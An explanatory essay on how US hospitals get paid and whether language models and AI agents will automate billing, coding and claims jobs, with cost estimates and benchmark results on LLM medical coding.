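# Whether language models will automate US hospital billing and claims work, and the evidence on job losses

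## How a hospital gets paid, and the argument that language models will do the work

In US health care, the revenue cycle is all the steps a hospital takes to get paid, from registering a patient to collecting the last dollar. Most of the money comes from insurers, both private health plans and the public programs Medicare (mainly for people over 65) and Medicaid (for people on low incomes). An insurer pays only after the hospital tells it who the patient was, what was wrong, what the staff did and why the patient needed it. Large hospitals employ hundreds of people to do this. Many people in and around the industry now expect large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to take over much of the work, because most of it is reading and writing. People who agree about the technology still disagree about whether the jobs would go too.

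The American Hospital Association's *The Case for Automating to Resolve Health Insurance Claim Denials*, a 2025 report sponsored by a software vendor, divides the revenue cycle into three parts. The front end runs from scheduling and registration to insurance checks. The middle covers documentation and coding, and the back end covers billing, disputes with insurers and collections. According to the report, many hospitals still do most of these tasks by hand, using spreadsheets, phones, faxes and email.

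### One pneumonia admission, from registration to final payment

In this invented example, a 70-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a fever, a cough and low oxygen. She has pneumonia, stays five nights and goes home. She has Medicare coverage through a private plan. The dollar amounts below are also invented.

A registration clerk, who works in what hospitals call "patient access," takes her name, date of birth and insurance card. The clerk uses these to check eligibility, which means whether her coverage is active that day and what share of the bill she will owe. This is usually an electronic query to the insurer, but sometimes a phone call or a search on the plan's website. Patient access staff also estimate her costs and screen her for charity care. The result is an account with the right person, member number and insurer on it. Small errors at this stage cost money weeks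 later. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade magazine, half of insurers' refusals to pay result from failures at the front end of the billing process, and a quarter of those from registration errors.

The next step is to get the insurer's approval. When the hospital must get it before giving a treatment, it is called prior authorization. If she had come for a planned knee replacement, staff would have sent the plan the surgeon's order and supporting notes before the surgery and waited for an approval number. Emergency care needs no advance approval, but her plan expects prompt notice that the hospital has admitted her and evidence that she is sick enough to need an inpatient bed rather than a cheaper, short stay under observation. A utilization review nurse at the hospital picks the relevant findings out of her chart (the oxygen readings, the chest X-ray) and sends them through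 the plan's web portal or by fax. The plan then approves the stay, refuses it or asks for more records.

Meanwhile the doctors and nurses are writing the record, which includes an admission note, daily progress notes, test results and a discharge summary. Each drug and scan also generates a charge, which the hospital's master price list ties to a billing code. Doctors write mainly for other clinicians, so their notes can lack details that billing requires, and hospitals employ documentation specialists, often nurses by training, to request them. Suppose her doctor writes "low oxygen, on 4 liters." A coder may not turn that into a diagnosis of acute respiratory failure, even if the numbers clearly suggest it, because a clinician has to name the condition. So a documentation specialist sends the doctor a query asking what condition the low oxygen reflects, and the doctor adds "acute respiratory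 failure" to the record.

After she goes home, the record passes to a medical coder, who translates it into the standard diagnosis and procedure codes that a bill must carry. The two main code sets are ICD-10, for diagnoses and inpatient procedures, and CPT, for physicians' and outpatient services. The coder reads the whole record, which runs to dozens of pages, and decides which condition chiefly explains the admission. Here it is pneumonia, which is coded J18.9 when nobody has identified the organism. The coder then adds codes for the secondary diagnoses, including the respiratory failure, and for any procedures, which completes a short list. The doctors bill for their own work on separate claims, with CPT codes. Federal job statistics place coders in a wider occupation, medical records specialists, who also compile and maintain patients' records, according to My Next Move's *Medical Records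 Specialists*, a Labor Department career guide.

Software then sorts the coded stay into a diagnosis-related group, or DRG, the category that sets a fixed payment for an inpatient stay. Medicare's system has three grades of ordinary pneumonia: with no significant complication, with a complication, and with a major one. Acute respiratory failure counts as major. If the plan pays $5,000 for the lowest grade and $9,000 for the highest, the three words the doctor added raise the payment by $4,000. An extra night in the hospital normally wouldn't change it. GeBBS, a billing services company, says a single missing secondary diagnosis can move a stay into another DRG.

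A billing clerk then combines the codes, charges, registration details and approval number into a claim, the coded bill that a hospital sends to an insurer. The clerk runs the claim through software that looks for errors, such as a missing field or a code that does not fit the patient's age, corrects whatever the software flags, and submits the claim electronically. A claim that the insurer's system accepts the first time without edits is called a clean claim. Open Exam Prep's *5.1 The Revenue Cycle Overview*, a study guide for people entering the field, gives a clean claim rate of 90 to 95 percent as a strong target.

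The insurer checks the claim against her coverage, the approval on file, its contract with the hospital and sometimes the medical record itself. It can pay in full, pay in part or refuse. While the hospital waits, follow-up staff ask the insurer for the claim's status. Each inquiry takes about 25 minutes by hand, according to industry figures that the American Hospital Association reproduces. The insurer accepts the pneumonia but rejects the respiratory failure, because its reviewer thinks the chart does not support the diagnosis, and it prices the stay at $5,000. This is downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower level than the hospital billed. It is one form of denial, an insurer's refusal to pay all or part of a claim or to authorize a treatment. The hospital receives a notice with the reason.

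A denials specialist reads the notice and identifies the problem. A wrong member number needs only a corrected claim, but a dispute over a diagnosis needs an appeal, which is a formal request that the insurer or an outside reviewer reverse the denial. Hospitals often give these appeals to nurses. The nurse checks the chart for the patient's oxygen readings and treatment, compares them with the accepted criteria for respiratory failure and the plan's own policy, and writes a letter before the deadline. If the plan upholds the denial, the hospital can appeal to a further level or give up. In this case, the plan reverses the denial and pays the missing $4,000. Dennis Laraway, chief financial officer of Cleveland Clinic, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital revenue cycle teams evolve as AI ‘arms race’ heats up* that insurers at first deny more than 15 percent of the system's claims, and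 that a long appeals process brings the figure below 2 percent.

The last step is to bill the patient, whose plan has set her share at $900. A billing clerk records the insurer's payments on her account, checks that they match the contract and sends her a statement for the rest. When she pays, the hospital has its $9,000, of which $8,100 came from the plan, and the account closes. Of the people who worked on the account, only the clinicians who treated her and the registration clerk had to meet her.

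### Why the work looks suited to language models

Nearly every step takes in text, such as notes, policies, a contract or a denial notice, and produces text, such as codes, a form or a letter. Written rules govern much of what happens in between, from coding guidelines to each plan's list of treatments that need approval. Staff do the work at a computer, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Records Specialists* describes the occupation as one of the few in health care with no hands-on patient care. The usual reasons for thinking health care is hard to automate, such as the need to lift patients or place needles, therefore mostly don't apply.

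Before language models, hospitals tried robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and if-then rules. It works as long as the rules stay the same. The American Hospital Association points out that codes, contracts, benefits and documentation requirements in the revenue cycle keep changing, and a person then has to rewrite the script. Such software also couldn't do much with doctors' written notes. Robert Wachter, a physician who runs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2026) that electronic records had disappointed partly because so much of the data was in narrative notes, which no software of the time could interpret. A language model can read such notes, and it can be given a changed rule as a new paragraph of instructions, with no reprogramming.

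Newer systems, called AI agents, go beyond reading and carry out a chain of steps by themselves, such as opening a plan's portal, finding a denial, pulling the relevant pages from the chart and drafting the appeal. The consulting firm McKinsey's *Agentic AI and the race to a touchless revenue cycle*, from January 2026, recommends that hospitals start by using agents at the back end. Work there, such as chasing unpaid claims and posting payments, takes many hours, follows patterns that software can learn, and is separate enough from treatment that a mistake is unlikely to affect a patient's care.

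### The replacement argument

Wachter is also prominent among those who expect job losses. In a December 2025 post, *Will The AI Jobpocalypse Hit Healthcare?*, Wachter predicted that AI would eliminate hundreds of thousands of health care jobs, with few of the losses falling on doctors, nurses and allied health professionals over the next decade. The post describes hundreds of people in the billing department of a large health system polishing documentation, drafting authorization requests and feeding paper into fax machines.

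Timothy Powell, an accountant who specializes in health care regulation, makes a narrower and more drastic forecast in RACmonitor's *Coders on Borrowed Time*. Powell expects medical coding to be among the first white-collar professions that machines largely take over. He forecasts that AI will code first and people will review its work until about 2027, that routine coding will become fully automatic between 2028 and 2033, and that machines will handle more than 80 percent of coding after 2035. He expects entry-level coding jobs to disappear by 2028 to 2030. Farr and Desjadon (2026), in *Addressing the Economic Reality of AI Transformation in Healthcare*, add prior authorization, billing, scheduling and intake to the list. Christina Farr is a health care journalist and investor, and Mike Desjadon is a chief executive with nearly two decades' experience around the revenue cycle. They consider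 at least half of the country's health care administrative cost automatable, and they write that "the pull is net reduction," though they grant that some roles will evolve.

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. Put together at full strength, it rests on four premises:

1. Language models can do the tasks accurately enough.
2. Hospitals will deploy them.
3. More claims, more disputes or more checking will not absorb the time saved.
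4. Hospitals will take the saving as fewer jobs.

The argument depends on all four. Even a model that coded a pneumonia stay perfectly would eliminate no jobs if the hospital never bought it, or bought it and had the coder review its output.

Software can code "accurately enough" without being perfect, because a hospital deciding whether to automate compares the software with its present staff, who also make mistakes and draw wages. Powell cites a 2023 journal article for the claim that models already match human coders across large workloads, but concedes that ambiguous or contradictory notes still need a person and that specialties such as oncology and neurosurgery are hard to automate. These exceptions weaken the argument only slightly. If routine stays make up most of the volume, automating them would eliminate most of the hours of work even if people still handled every hard case.

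Proponents' case that hospitals will deploy the models is mainly financial. Wachter told Tradeoffs that for twenty years health care met each new complication by hiring, so when insurers demanded more authorizations, the billing department grew. Leaders now conclude that "we can't afford all of these humans," and in many cases they can't find them either. Powell argues that hospitals that refuse the technology will lose out to those that use it to cut costs and get paid faster. Powell also cites a Black Book Research survey in which 65 percent of hospital finance chiefs expected to replace at least half of their coders with AI by 2030. McKinsey estimates that AI could cut the cost to collect (what a hospital spends on the revenue cycle, as a share of the money it collects) by 30 to 60 percent. McKinsey does not predict job losses, and insists that a human will always stay in the loop. But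 it describes the work as labor-intensive, so a proponent can reasonably argue that a saving of that size would have to come from labor.

The premise about absorption matters because automation can increase the number of items staff handle while reducing the time each one takes. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 denials a year and appeals 40 percent of them at one hour each, for a total of 4,000 hours. If software halves the time per appeal, some appeals that were not worth the effort become worthwhile. If the hospital then appeals 80 percent of denials, its staff still spend 4,000 hours. The initial appeal rate is realistic, since McKinsey reports that hospitals leave as many as 60 percent of denied claims unappealed. Insurers have the same tools, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health care technology, warns that rapid deployment by both sides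 risks more activity with no reduction in cost.

A proponent can reply that cheaper billing does not increase hospital admissions, so the number of stays to code is roughly fixed. The backlog of unappealed denials is also finite, so once the hospital has contested every denial worth contesting, further gains in speed must free up staff time. And if the software does the additional work, a rise in volume need not require any staff time.

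A hospital with spare coding hours can shrink its staff without layoffs by not replacing coders who retire. This still counts as displacement, which means a fall in an occupation's employment caused by a technology. Wachter expects tight margins to push health systems to hire fewer people and equip the rest with software. Wachter's post gives an example from clinical documentation, a field related to billing. UCSF once supplied human scribes, often premedical students on a gap year, to write up visits for about 100 of its busiest clinicians. Thousands of its doctors now use an ambient scribe, software that listens to the visit and drafts the note, at a fraction of the former cost. Farr and Desjadon expect executives to protect their staff for a while, until the executives' own bonuses depend on cutting jobs.

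Managers can use the time saved by automation to handle more work instead of cutting staff. Pennic (2026), in *Innovaccer-CHIME 2030 Survey Reveals AI Will Automate Nearly Two-Thirds of Administrative Work*, reports on a vendor's survey of 73 health system leaders. The front-runners among them expect to automate about 62 percent of administrative tasks by 2030 and to use the freed capacity to do three times the work with the same staff.

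### The executives' answer

Most hospital executives who speak publicly about the subject say that AI will change revenue cycle management (RCM) jobs, not eliminate them. Scheetz (2026), in *AI will transform, not replace, RCM jobs*, collected several of their statements. Paul LePage, who runs the revenue cycle at UC Davis Health, said that AI finds patterns in denials, organizes work queues and automates simple tasks, but does not interpret contracts, set strategy toward insurers or judge when to escalate a dispute. Drew von Eschenbach of UW Medicine stressed that the tools themselves take work to plan, test and maintain. Heather Dunn of Novant Health said that AI already helps write appeal letters there, has helped recover millions of dollars and frees employees for higher-value tasks.

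Nikki Harper of Mayo Clinic, whose slogan is "elevate, not eliminate," gives the clearest account of what those tasks might be in *The Future of the Revenue Cycle* (Loeffler, 2026). Harper's example is the staff who now check the status of claims one at a time and know how particular insurers behave. In future they might study trends across thousands of claims, or fix whatever keeps causing a denial, say by changing how a physician documents a condition. RACmonitor's *AI Isn’t Replacing Coders; It’s Changing What They Review*, which appeared on the same site as Powell's forecast, applies the idea to coders, whose work in many cases becomes more complex as software takes the easy records.

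Executives also cite a shortage of workers as a reason to automate. Aron Klein of Carle Health, an eight-hospital system based in Illinois, told Becker's that few candidates are available for coding and follow-up jobs, so hiring more people is often unrealistic. Where jobs are unfilled, software can do the work without displacing anyone.

The executives are not unanimous. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Will AI replace healthcare jobs?*, Kristin Myers of Northwell Health said that AI may fully replace certain administrative roles, but she expected it to have a greater effect by helping staff. Gerard Brogan, Northwell's chief revenue officer, told Loeffler that coders are becoming hard to recruit because newcomers can see that autonomous coding tools are coming. These tools code a record and send the claim on with no person reviewing it. Brogan compared the newcomers to someone thinking of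 becoming a blacksmith as the Model T comes out of the factory. By his account, the technology that is supposed to relieve the shortage of coders is partly causing it.

Much of this is compatible with what the proponents say. Farr and Desjadon also expect people to move into "exception management," handling cases that software cannot settle. The two sides disagree about how many of these jobs there will be for each routine job lost, and Harper gives no number in the example of the claim-status staff. Wachter distrusts the reassurances about jobs. During research for a book on AI in medicine, the head of an AI start-up told Wachter about hospital chief operating officers who promise their boards lower labor expenses and then tell their staff, "None of you are losing your job."

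## The size and growth of the administrative load

Published figures for the annual cost of health care administration in the United States range from about $26 billion to $1 trillion, mostly because they count different things. The largest include everything other than patient care, at insurers as well as hospitals, while the smallest cover a single activity, such as disputing denied claims. Hospitals' spending on the revenue cycle, which matters most for billing and claims jobs, falls in between and is hard to estimate precisely.

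### What the estimates count

Rediger (2026), in *AI as Administrative Infrastructure*, puts all administration at 15 to 30 percent of US health spending, or roughly $600 billion to $1 trillion a year. *Neural Machine Translation–Based Automated Current Procedural Terminology Classification System Using Procedure Text* cites a calculation by David Himmelstein and colleagues of $812 billion for 2017, or $2,497 per person. These totals include the cost of executives, lawyers and accountants as well as billing staff.

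Jiwani, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014), in *Billing and insurance-related administrative costs in United States' health care*, estimated that billing and insurance work, one part of administration, cost $471 billion in 2012. They multiplied national spending in each sector by the share of revenue that the sector devotes to such work. Hospitals accounted for only $74 billion. Insurers accounted for $233 billion, including private insurers' profits, and doctors' practices and other providers accounted for the rest. The hospital figure depends on a single rate, 8.5 percent of revenue, which is the midpoint of a range that an earlier study found in California in 2001. With other plausible rates, the national total could be anywhere from $330 billion to $597 billion. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later estimated it at $496 billion. Most of this money is spent outside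 hospitals, so a figure of half a trillion dollars overstates what automating hospital billing could save.

Some figures cover only the administrative costs that researchers consider unnecessary. Gilson (2022), writing for Stanford's business school, gives a figure of more than $250 billion a year.

The latest annual index from CAQH (2025), an industry body that surveys insurers and providers, covers only the routine exchanges between the two sides, such as eligibility checks, claims, status inquiries and payment notices. In medical care, these exchanges cost insurers and providers a combined $75.3 billion. The index leaves out coding the record, querying doctors and writing appeals.

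The smallest of the well-known figures, $25.7 billion for 2023, comes from Premier's *Claims Adjudication Costs Providers $25.7 Billion*. Premier is a purchasing group for hospitals that also sells prior authorization software. Its survey of 280 member hospitals found that insurers initially denied about 15 percent of claims and that contesting a denial cost $57.23 on average, nearly all of it for labor. Premier calculated the total by applying both numbers to the 3 billion medical claims that US insurers process each year.

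This extrapolation is weak. Fierce Healthcare's *Providers 'potentially wasted' almost $18B in 2023 overturning claims denials, Premier estimates* notes that the 3 billion is a count from 2020. It covers all medical claims, including those from small doctors' offices, while the cost per dispute comes from hospitals. The method also applies the $57.23 cost to every refusal, although hospitals leave many unappealed. Premier reports a 23 percent increase from $19.7 billion in 2022, but the actual difference between the two totals is 30 percent. Both totals imply about 450 million refusals, so the whole increase comes from a higher reported cost per dispute.

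### The cost of a single bill

*Administrative Costs Associated With Physician Billing and Insurance-Related Activities* (Tseng, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) estimates the cost of billing at one academic health system in North Carolina. The researchers interviewed 27 administrators and 34 physicians, mapped the steps a bill goes through, and multiplied the minutes at each step by the pay of the person who does it. Billing took 13 minutes and cost $20.49 for a primary care visit, 73 minutes and $124.26 for a general inpatient stay (the category that would include the pneumonia admission), and 100 minutes and $215.10 for inpatient surgery. The system had about 1,600 physicians and more than 1,500 full-time-equivalent billing staff.

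Hospital billing accounted for $44.43 of the $124.26, mostly for coding. Registration accounted for $16.48 and physicians' time for $13.29. Overhead, which includes the building, information technology and human resources, was the largest item at $45.84. Software that took over the coding would not reduce this overhead at first, and would add some of its own.

These numbers come from a model of the process, not a sample of actual bills, and they are probably low. They omit, for example, the cost of negotiating contracts with insurers and everything the insurers spend. The system was large and centralized, and the researchers found no obvious duplication or other waste in its billing office. That suggests the cost comes mainly from what insurers require, and that better management alone would not remove much of it.

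In *Billing And Insurance–Related Administrative Costs*, Richman, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) used the same method at six sites in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore. Processing an inpatient bill cost $6 at the Canadian site, after adjustment for price differences. Costs at the German, Dutch and Singaporean sites were also well below the US cost, and only the Australian site came close, at 80 percent. Coding was the largest expense in the United States and Australia. Dutch doctors choose codes that serve as both the medical documentation and the bill, so their hospitals need no separate coders.

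The comparison is only suggestive. The researchers studied hospitals that agreed to give them access, usually one per country, and the German sample covered a single specialty and only privately insured patients. The Canadian figure may also be too low to be a good target, because Ontario's doctors bill the province largely on an honor system. In 2018 the province's auditor warned that the government was doing too little to police fraud.

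Comparisons of whole hospitals show a smaller gap. Richman and colleagues cite a study of 2010 and 2011 data which found that administration made up 25.3 percent of hospital spending in the United States, 19.8 percent in the Netherlands, 15.5 percent in England and 12.4 percent in Canada. The US share is about twice the Canadian share, while the per-bill figures for a nonsurgical stay differ about twentyfold.

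### Has the load grown?

A widely shared chart shows the number of health care administrators growing much faster than the number of doctors since the 1970s. *The rise (and rise) of the healthcare administrator* (Cantlupe, 2017) puts the increases between 1975 and 2010 at 3,200 percent for administrators and 150 percent for physicians. Cantlupe credits the figures to Physicians for a National Health Program, which campaigns for a single public insurer, and says the group used federal statistics. The group has also published a version that shows administrators increasing by over 3,800 percent since 1970.

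In Mother Jones' *Join Me On a Dive Down the Rabbit Hole*, the journalist Kevin Drum tried to trace the chart to its origin. The early part matched a graph by Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler, the group's founders, that ended in 1987. After that, the number of administrators jumps between 1993 and 1996, and Drum could not find out why. The chart shows a fourfold increase from 1987 to 1999, but Himmelstein and Woolhandler's estimate of administrative costs rose about 80 percent over the same period, after adjusting for inflation and population growth. Drum suspected that the jump came from a reclassification of jobs or a mistake, which later versions of the chart copied. He found no reliable federal count of administrators. He roughly estimated that administration had grown 50 to 100 percent more than health care as a whole since 1970.

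The share of health workers in administrative jobs is a better measure of administrative growth than the raw number, because the whole sector has grown greatly. Himmelstein, Lewontin and Woolhandler based their count in *Who Administers?* on workers' descriptions of what they did, because accounting categories often combine clinical and clerical costs. Jiwani and colleagues put the administrative share at 27 percent in 1993, up 40 percent from 1968. Drum's estimate for 2018 is 28 to 30 percent. If these figures are comparable, most of the increase came before the mid-1990s.

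A newer series, which covers only managers, shows fast growth. In *The Growth in Healthcare Administrators since 2004 in the United States*, Nelson, Nikolov and Schulman (2026) found that the number of managers rose from 224,070 in 2004 to 565,840 in 2024, or from 0.48 to 0.73 per physician. The ratio was flat until 2010 and has climbed since. The data cover people who plan or direct health services anywhere in the sector, including public health agencies, but exclude coders and billing clerks, so the count could keep rising even if billing departments shrank. Nelson and colleagues warn that the government often reclassifies jobs in this survey, and that good data on the administrative workforce are not readily available.

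Hospitals' accounts show less change. Every hospital that Medicare pays must file an annual cost report, which includes a category for "administrative and general" costs. Handlon, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in hospital administrative costs*, found that this category rose from 20.0 to 21.0 percent of total expenses at urban hospitals between 2011 and 2022, and from 16.9 to 17.6 percent at rural ones. In dollars, it nearly doubled at the average urban hospital, but so did total expenses. Administrative salaries fell from 4.4 to 3.6 percent of urban hospitals' expenses. This doesn't necessarily mean fewer people did the work, because a hospital that outsources its billing pays a vendor instead of its own staff.

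Dey (2026), in *Who measures the measurers*, found a median administrative share of 17.9 percent at nonprofit hospitals in fiscal 2023, almost the same as two years earlier. Dey notes that the category misses much billing and insurance work, which partly explains why other estimates run from 25 to 49 percent. Hospitals also mislabel nearly half of the dollars they report in administrative subcategories, according to Rediger. Dey also says that administrative staff at nonprofit hospitals have grown more than five times as fast as frontline clinical staff since 2003. But one of the sources cited for Dey's graph of this growth dates from 1991, and another is the study by Handlon and colleagues, whose main tables do not count administrative staff separately.

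Together, the better data show that administrative spending started high and has grown at roughly the same rate as hospitals. They don't show whether the number of revenue cycle workers per hospital has gone up or down.

### Why getting paid takes so much work

A US hospital deals with hundreds of commercial insurers and Medicare Advantage plans (private Medicare plans), as well as state Medicaid programs and employers that insure their own workers. Each has its own benefits, networks and documentation standards. Rediger counts thousands of combinations of plan and product. Tseng and colleagues attribute the costs they measured largely to these differences.

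Hospitals in Premier's survey for 2022 spent an average of $0.79 per claim pursuing payment from traditional Medicare, $47.77 from Medicare Advantage plans and $63.76 from commercial insurers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Providers 'wasted' $10.6B in 2022 overturning claims denials, survey finds*. The same hospitals treated and billed for all these patients, so most of the difference presumably comes from how the insurers behave.

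The number of insurers can't fully explain the US administrative load, because Germany and the Netherlands have many insurers too. Richman and colleagues point out that in both countries contract terms are the same for most billing codes, and individual hospitals and insurers negotiate only a small fraction of the prices. In the United States, each insurer typically imposes its own forms and prices.

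Billing also takes more work because so much money depends on coded detail. In the pneumonia example, three words in the chart were worth $4,000, so the hospital has reason to pay someone to look for those words and the insurer has reason to pay someone to challenge them. Ontario's hospitals get most of their money from the government as an overall budget, so a more severe diagnosis on one patient's record matters much less.

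The rules also keep changing. New ICD-10 codes and DRG rules take effect every October and new CPT codes every January, and insurers revise their own policies in between. Staff need new training for each change.

### What earlier automation removed

Hospitals have been automating this work for decades, starting with electronic claims, which replaced printing, mailing and retyping paper forms. The table shows that this change is essentially complete. Its electronic shares come from CAQH's 2025 index, and its minutes of providers' staff time come from the previous year's index, which the American Hospital Association reproduces.

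| Exchange with the insurer | Fully electronic | Minutes by hand | Minutes electronically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | 96% | 16 | 4 |
| Prior authorization | 40% | 24 | 10 |
| Claim submission | 98% | 12 | 5 |
| Attachments (supporting records) | 24% | 11 | 7 |
| Claim status inquiry | 81% | 25 | 7 |
| Claim payment | 78% | 8 | 5 |
| Payment explanation | 87% | 9 | 5 |

Prior authorization and attachments, in which the hospital has to show why a patient needed care, remain the least electronic exchanges. An electronic prior authorization still takes ten minutes of work, which limits the savings from converting more exchanges. Medical exchanges cost $83 billion in the 2024 index, and CAQH calculated that making them all fully electronic would have cut this only to $64.6 billion.

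CAQH also says the industry avoided $258 billion in administrative costs in the latest year. That figure compares actual spending with a hypothetical case where staff handle every exchange by hand. But staff would not make tens of billions of phone calls, since many eligibility checks and status inquiries happen only because they have become cheap.

Between the 2023 and 2025 indexes, the volume of medical exchanges rose from 55.1 billion to 68.8 billion, while spending fell from $82.7 billion to $75.3 billion. The average cost per exchange fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. If volume had stayed the same, the lower cost would have cut spending by about $22 billion, three times the actual fall. By this estimate, growth in volume offset roughly two-thirds of that saving, or somewhat less if the added exchanges were cheaper than average. Automation did reduce total cost, but all of the drop came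 in a single year, and the index depends on voluntary surveys.

Estimates of the savings still available from full adoption of electronic standards have also risen. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that full adoption could save another $9.8 billion a year. Its *Fully adopting transactions standards could save $16.3 billion a year* gave a figure of $16.3 billion based on 2019 data, and CAQH now estimates about $21 billion. The surveys may not be fully comparable, but growing volume and more expensive manual work have kept adding to the total.

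The federal government spent $38 billion on the transition to electronic health records, according to *AI Cannot Fix a Broken Claims Paradigm* (Berenji and colleagues, 2026). The records spared staff from fetching paper charts, and they generate many charges automatically. Federal officials had also promised streamlined billing and lower costs. Tseng and colleagues studied a health system that had installed electronic records in 2014, and found that billing took 14.5 percent of its primary care revenue. Studies from before these systems spread had put physicians' billing costs at 10 to 14 percent. Those studies used different methods, so the comparison can't prove that costs rose, but nothing suggests a large fall. Some of the work had moved to doctors, who now enter codes and billing details themselves. When Tseng and colleagues counted the full price of the record system as a billing cost,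 their estimate of the cost per bill rose by 44 to 68 percent.

Computer-assisted coding software scans a record for phrases that match known diagnoses and suggests codes, which a coder accepts or rejects. This shortens the coder's search. Robotic process automation could copy a claim's status from an insurer's portal into the billing system, but it stopped working when the insurer redesigned the page.

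Singapore's public hospitals bill under simpler conditions than American hospitals, with uniform rates and a highly automated system. Software or lower-paid staff enter the roughly 70,000 charge codes. Processing a bill there costs 17 percent of the American amount, but Richman and colleagues attribute only 16 points of the 83-point difference to less working time. They attribute 40 points to lower pay and 26 to giving the work to lower-paid grades of staff.

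Berenji and colleagues argue that automation by hospitals is also vulnerable because insurers control the process. An insurer that wants to delay payment can change its requirements so that the hospital's automation no longer works. They propose that insurers specify in advance exactly what data they need to pay a claim, and that electronic health record vendors charge insurers for every later change.

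## Coding claims from the medical record

Unlike older computer-assisted coding software, a language model can attempt the whole task, from reading the notes to producing the ordered list of codes that goes on the claim. Researchers have tested this many times since 2024, with scores ranging from almost zero to about 70 percent depending on the model, the records and the setup. Two teams of human coders working from the same notes disagreed on about a quarter of the codes, so a low score doesn't always mean bad coding.

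### From the notes to a list of codes

*Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows the steps Britain's National Health Service teaches its human coders. The system gives the same language model different instructions at each step. Several of the researchers who built it work at Corti, which sells coding software.

The model first looks for facts that need a code. For the pneumonia patient, these would include the pneumonia, the acute respiratory failure and any long-term illness that staff treated during the stay. The model should exclude conditions that doctors ruled out and old problems copied forward from earlier notes. US coders may code a suspected diagnosis for an inpatient but not for an outpatient. Motzfeldt and colleagues found that their system often missed abbreviations such as "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke), remarks such as "quit smoking,"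 and drug names that imply a condition.

Next, the model must match each fact to one of more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. Human coders start from an alphabetical index of medical terms, and software can search the same index. It converts the phrase from the record and every index entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the entries closest to the phrase. The model uses context to choose among them. For example, "sepsis" appears 39 times in ICD-10, and the right code is A22.7 if the cause was anthrax but T81.44 if the sepsis followed a procedure.

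The index often leads only to a general code, so the model checks the full code list for the most specific code that the record supports. It also applies the 115-page official guidelines. Some codes cannot be used together, and some require an additional code. If the patient had broken a hip in a fall, the guidelines would call for separate codes for the fracture, the fall and the place where it happened.

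Finally, the model removes conflicts between the codes and puts them in order. The order affects payment because the first code, for the main diagnosis, largely determines the DRG.

A hospital that expects audits also wants to tie each code to words in the record. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a prototype that enforces this, using invented cases and a fee list modeled on Germany's. The model must quote the passage that supports each billed item. Ordinary software then checks that the passage occurs in the record and does not approve the item if it is missing. This catches invented quotations, but it can't verify that a genuine quotation supports the code.

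### Bare prompts, trained models and agents

Most studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the software's codes that are right) with recall (the share of the right codes that the software found). Suppose a record should have ten codes, and the software lists eight, of which six are right. Precision is 6/8, or 75 percent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 percent. The F1 score is

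2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 67 percent.

The F1 scores below are all on a scale from 0 to 100.

Language models got their bad reputation as medical coders from tests that made them produce codes from memory. In 2024, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*. They collected more than 27,000 codes from a year of routine care, gave each code's description to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B, and asked for the code. All four models got fewer than half exactly right. GPT-4 did best, with 45.9 percent on ICD-9, the older set of diagnosis codes.

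This test was narrow, since the models were not given a patient's record and a simple lookup table would have scored 100 percent. But models still have this weakness. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, an October 2026 study, a model that could request descriptions of the right codes scored only 44 on one set of notes because it produced codes that were close but wrong. Hospitals don't need to rely on a model's memory, however, because anyone can download the ICD-10 code set.

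Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* reports that researchers there got much better results in 2025 by letting the model review similar past cases. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) had 33 models choose codes from a list of search results for each of 437 short clinical phrases. GPT-4.5 did best, with an F1 of 87, but taking the first search result scored 80. The phrases were in Brazilian Portuguese, and the code set was a primary care one with only about 1,300 categories. Still, the result suggests that finding a code for a known condition is fairly easy. In hospital records, much of the difficulty is deciding which statements to code.

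#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task, in this case notes paired with their codes. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same small models, using MIMIC-IV, a research collection of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. With prompts alone, the Qwen3-4B model never scored above 3.0 on the full set of codes, partly because it often failed to give its answer in the required format. Training on coded notes raised the score to 52.0, and further training that rewarded more accurate lists of codes raised it to 58.7.

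That only brought the model level with PLM-ICD, a much smaller system from 2022, which scored 59.6. PLM-ICD is a classifier that calculates a probability for every code on a fixed list and assigns those above a cutoff. It does well on codes that appear often in its training records, but it cannot assign a code that is missing from them.

Fine-tuning also raises a privacy problem, because a model can memorize parts of the patient records it trains on. Veradigm, a health technology company, and the data company Snowflake avoided the problem by training on synthetic charts that a language model wrote to fit chosen codes. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on these charts raised the F1 score of Llama 3-70B from 18 to 70 on diagnosis codes and from 19 to 74 on CPT codes.

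But the test charts came from the same process as the training charts. Clinical experts reviewed the labels on 100 synthetic charts, and the model's F1 against the labels they accepted was only 44. It found 86 percent of the accepted codes, but fewer than a third of the codes it proposed were among them, so a coder using such a tool would have to delete about two of every three suggestions. The score of 70 therefore reflects how well the model learned Veradigm's labeling process more than how well it would do on real records.

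#### Agents

An agent searches the index and reads the rules while it works, so it can assign codes it never saw in training. Motzfeldt and colleagues' four-step system raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 28 to 38 on records from the same Boston hospital. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 43, and OpenAI's o4-mini reached 41. PLM-ICD still did better, with 48. These tests limited the choice to about 1,000 codes. When the Llama version had to choose from all 70,000, its score fell to 32. Motzfeldt and colleagues concluded that no existing method was ready to replace human coders, and that developers should build tools to assist them.

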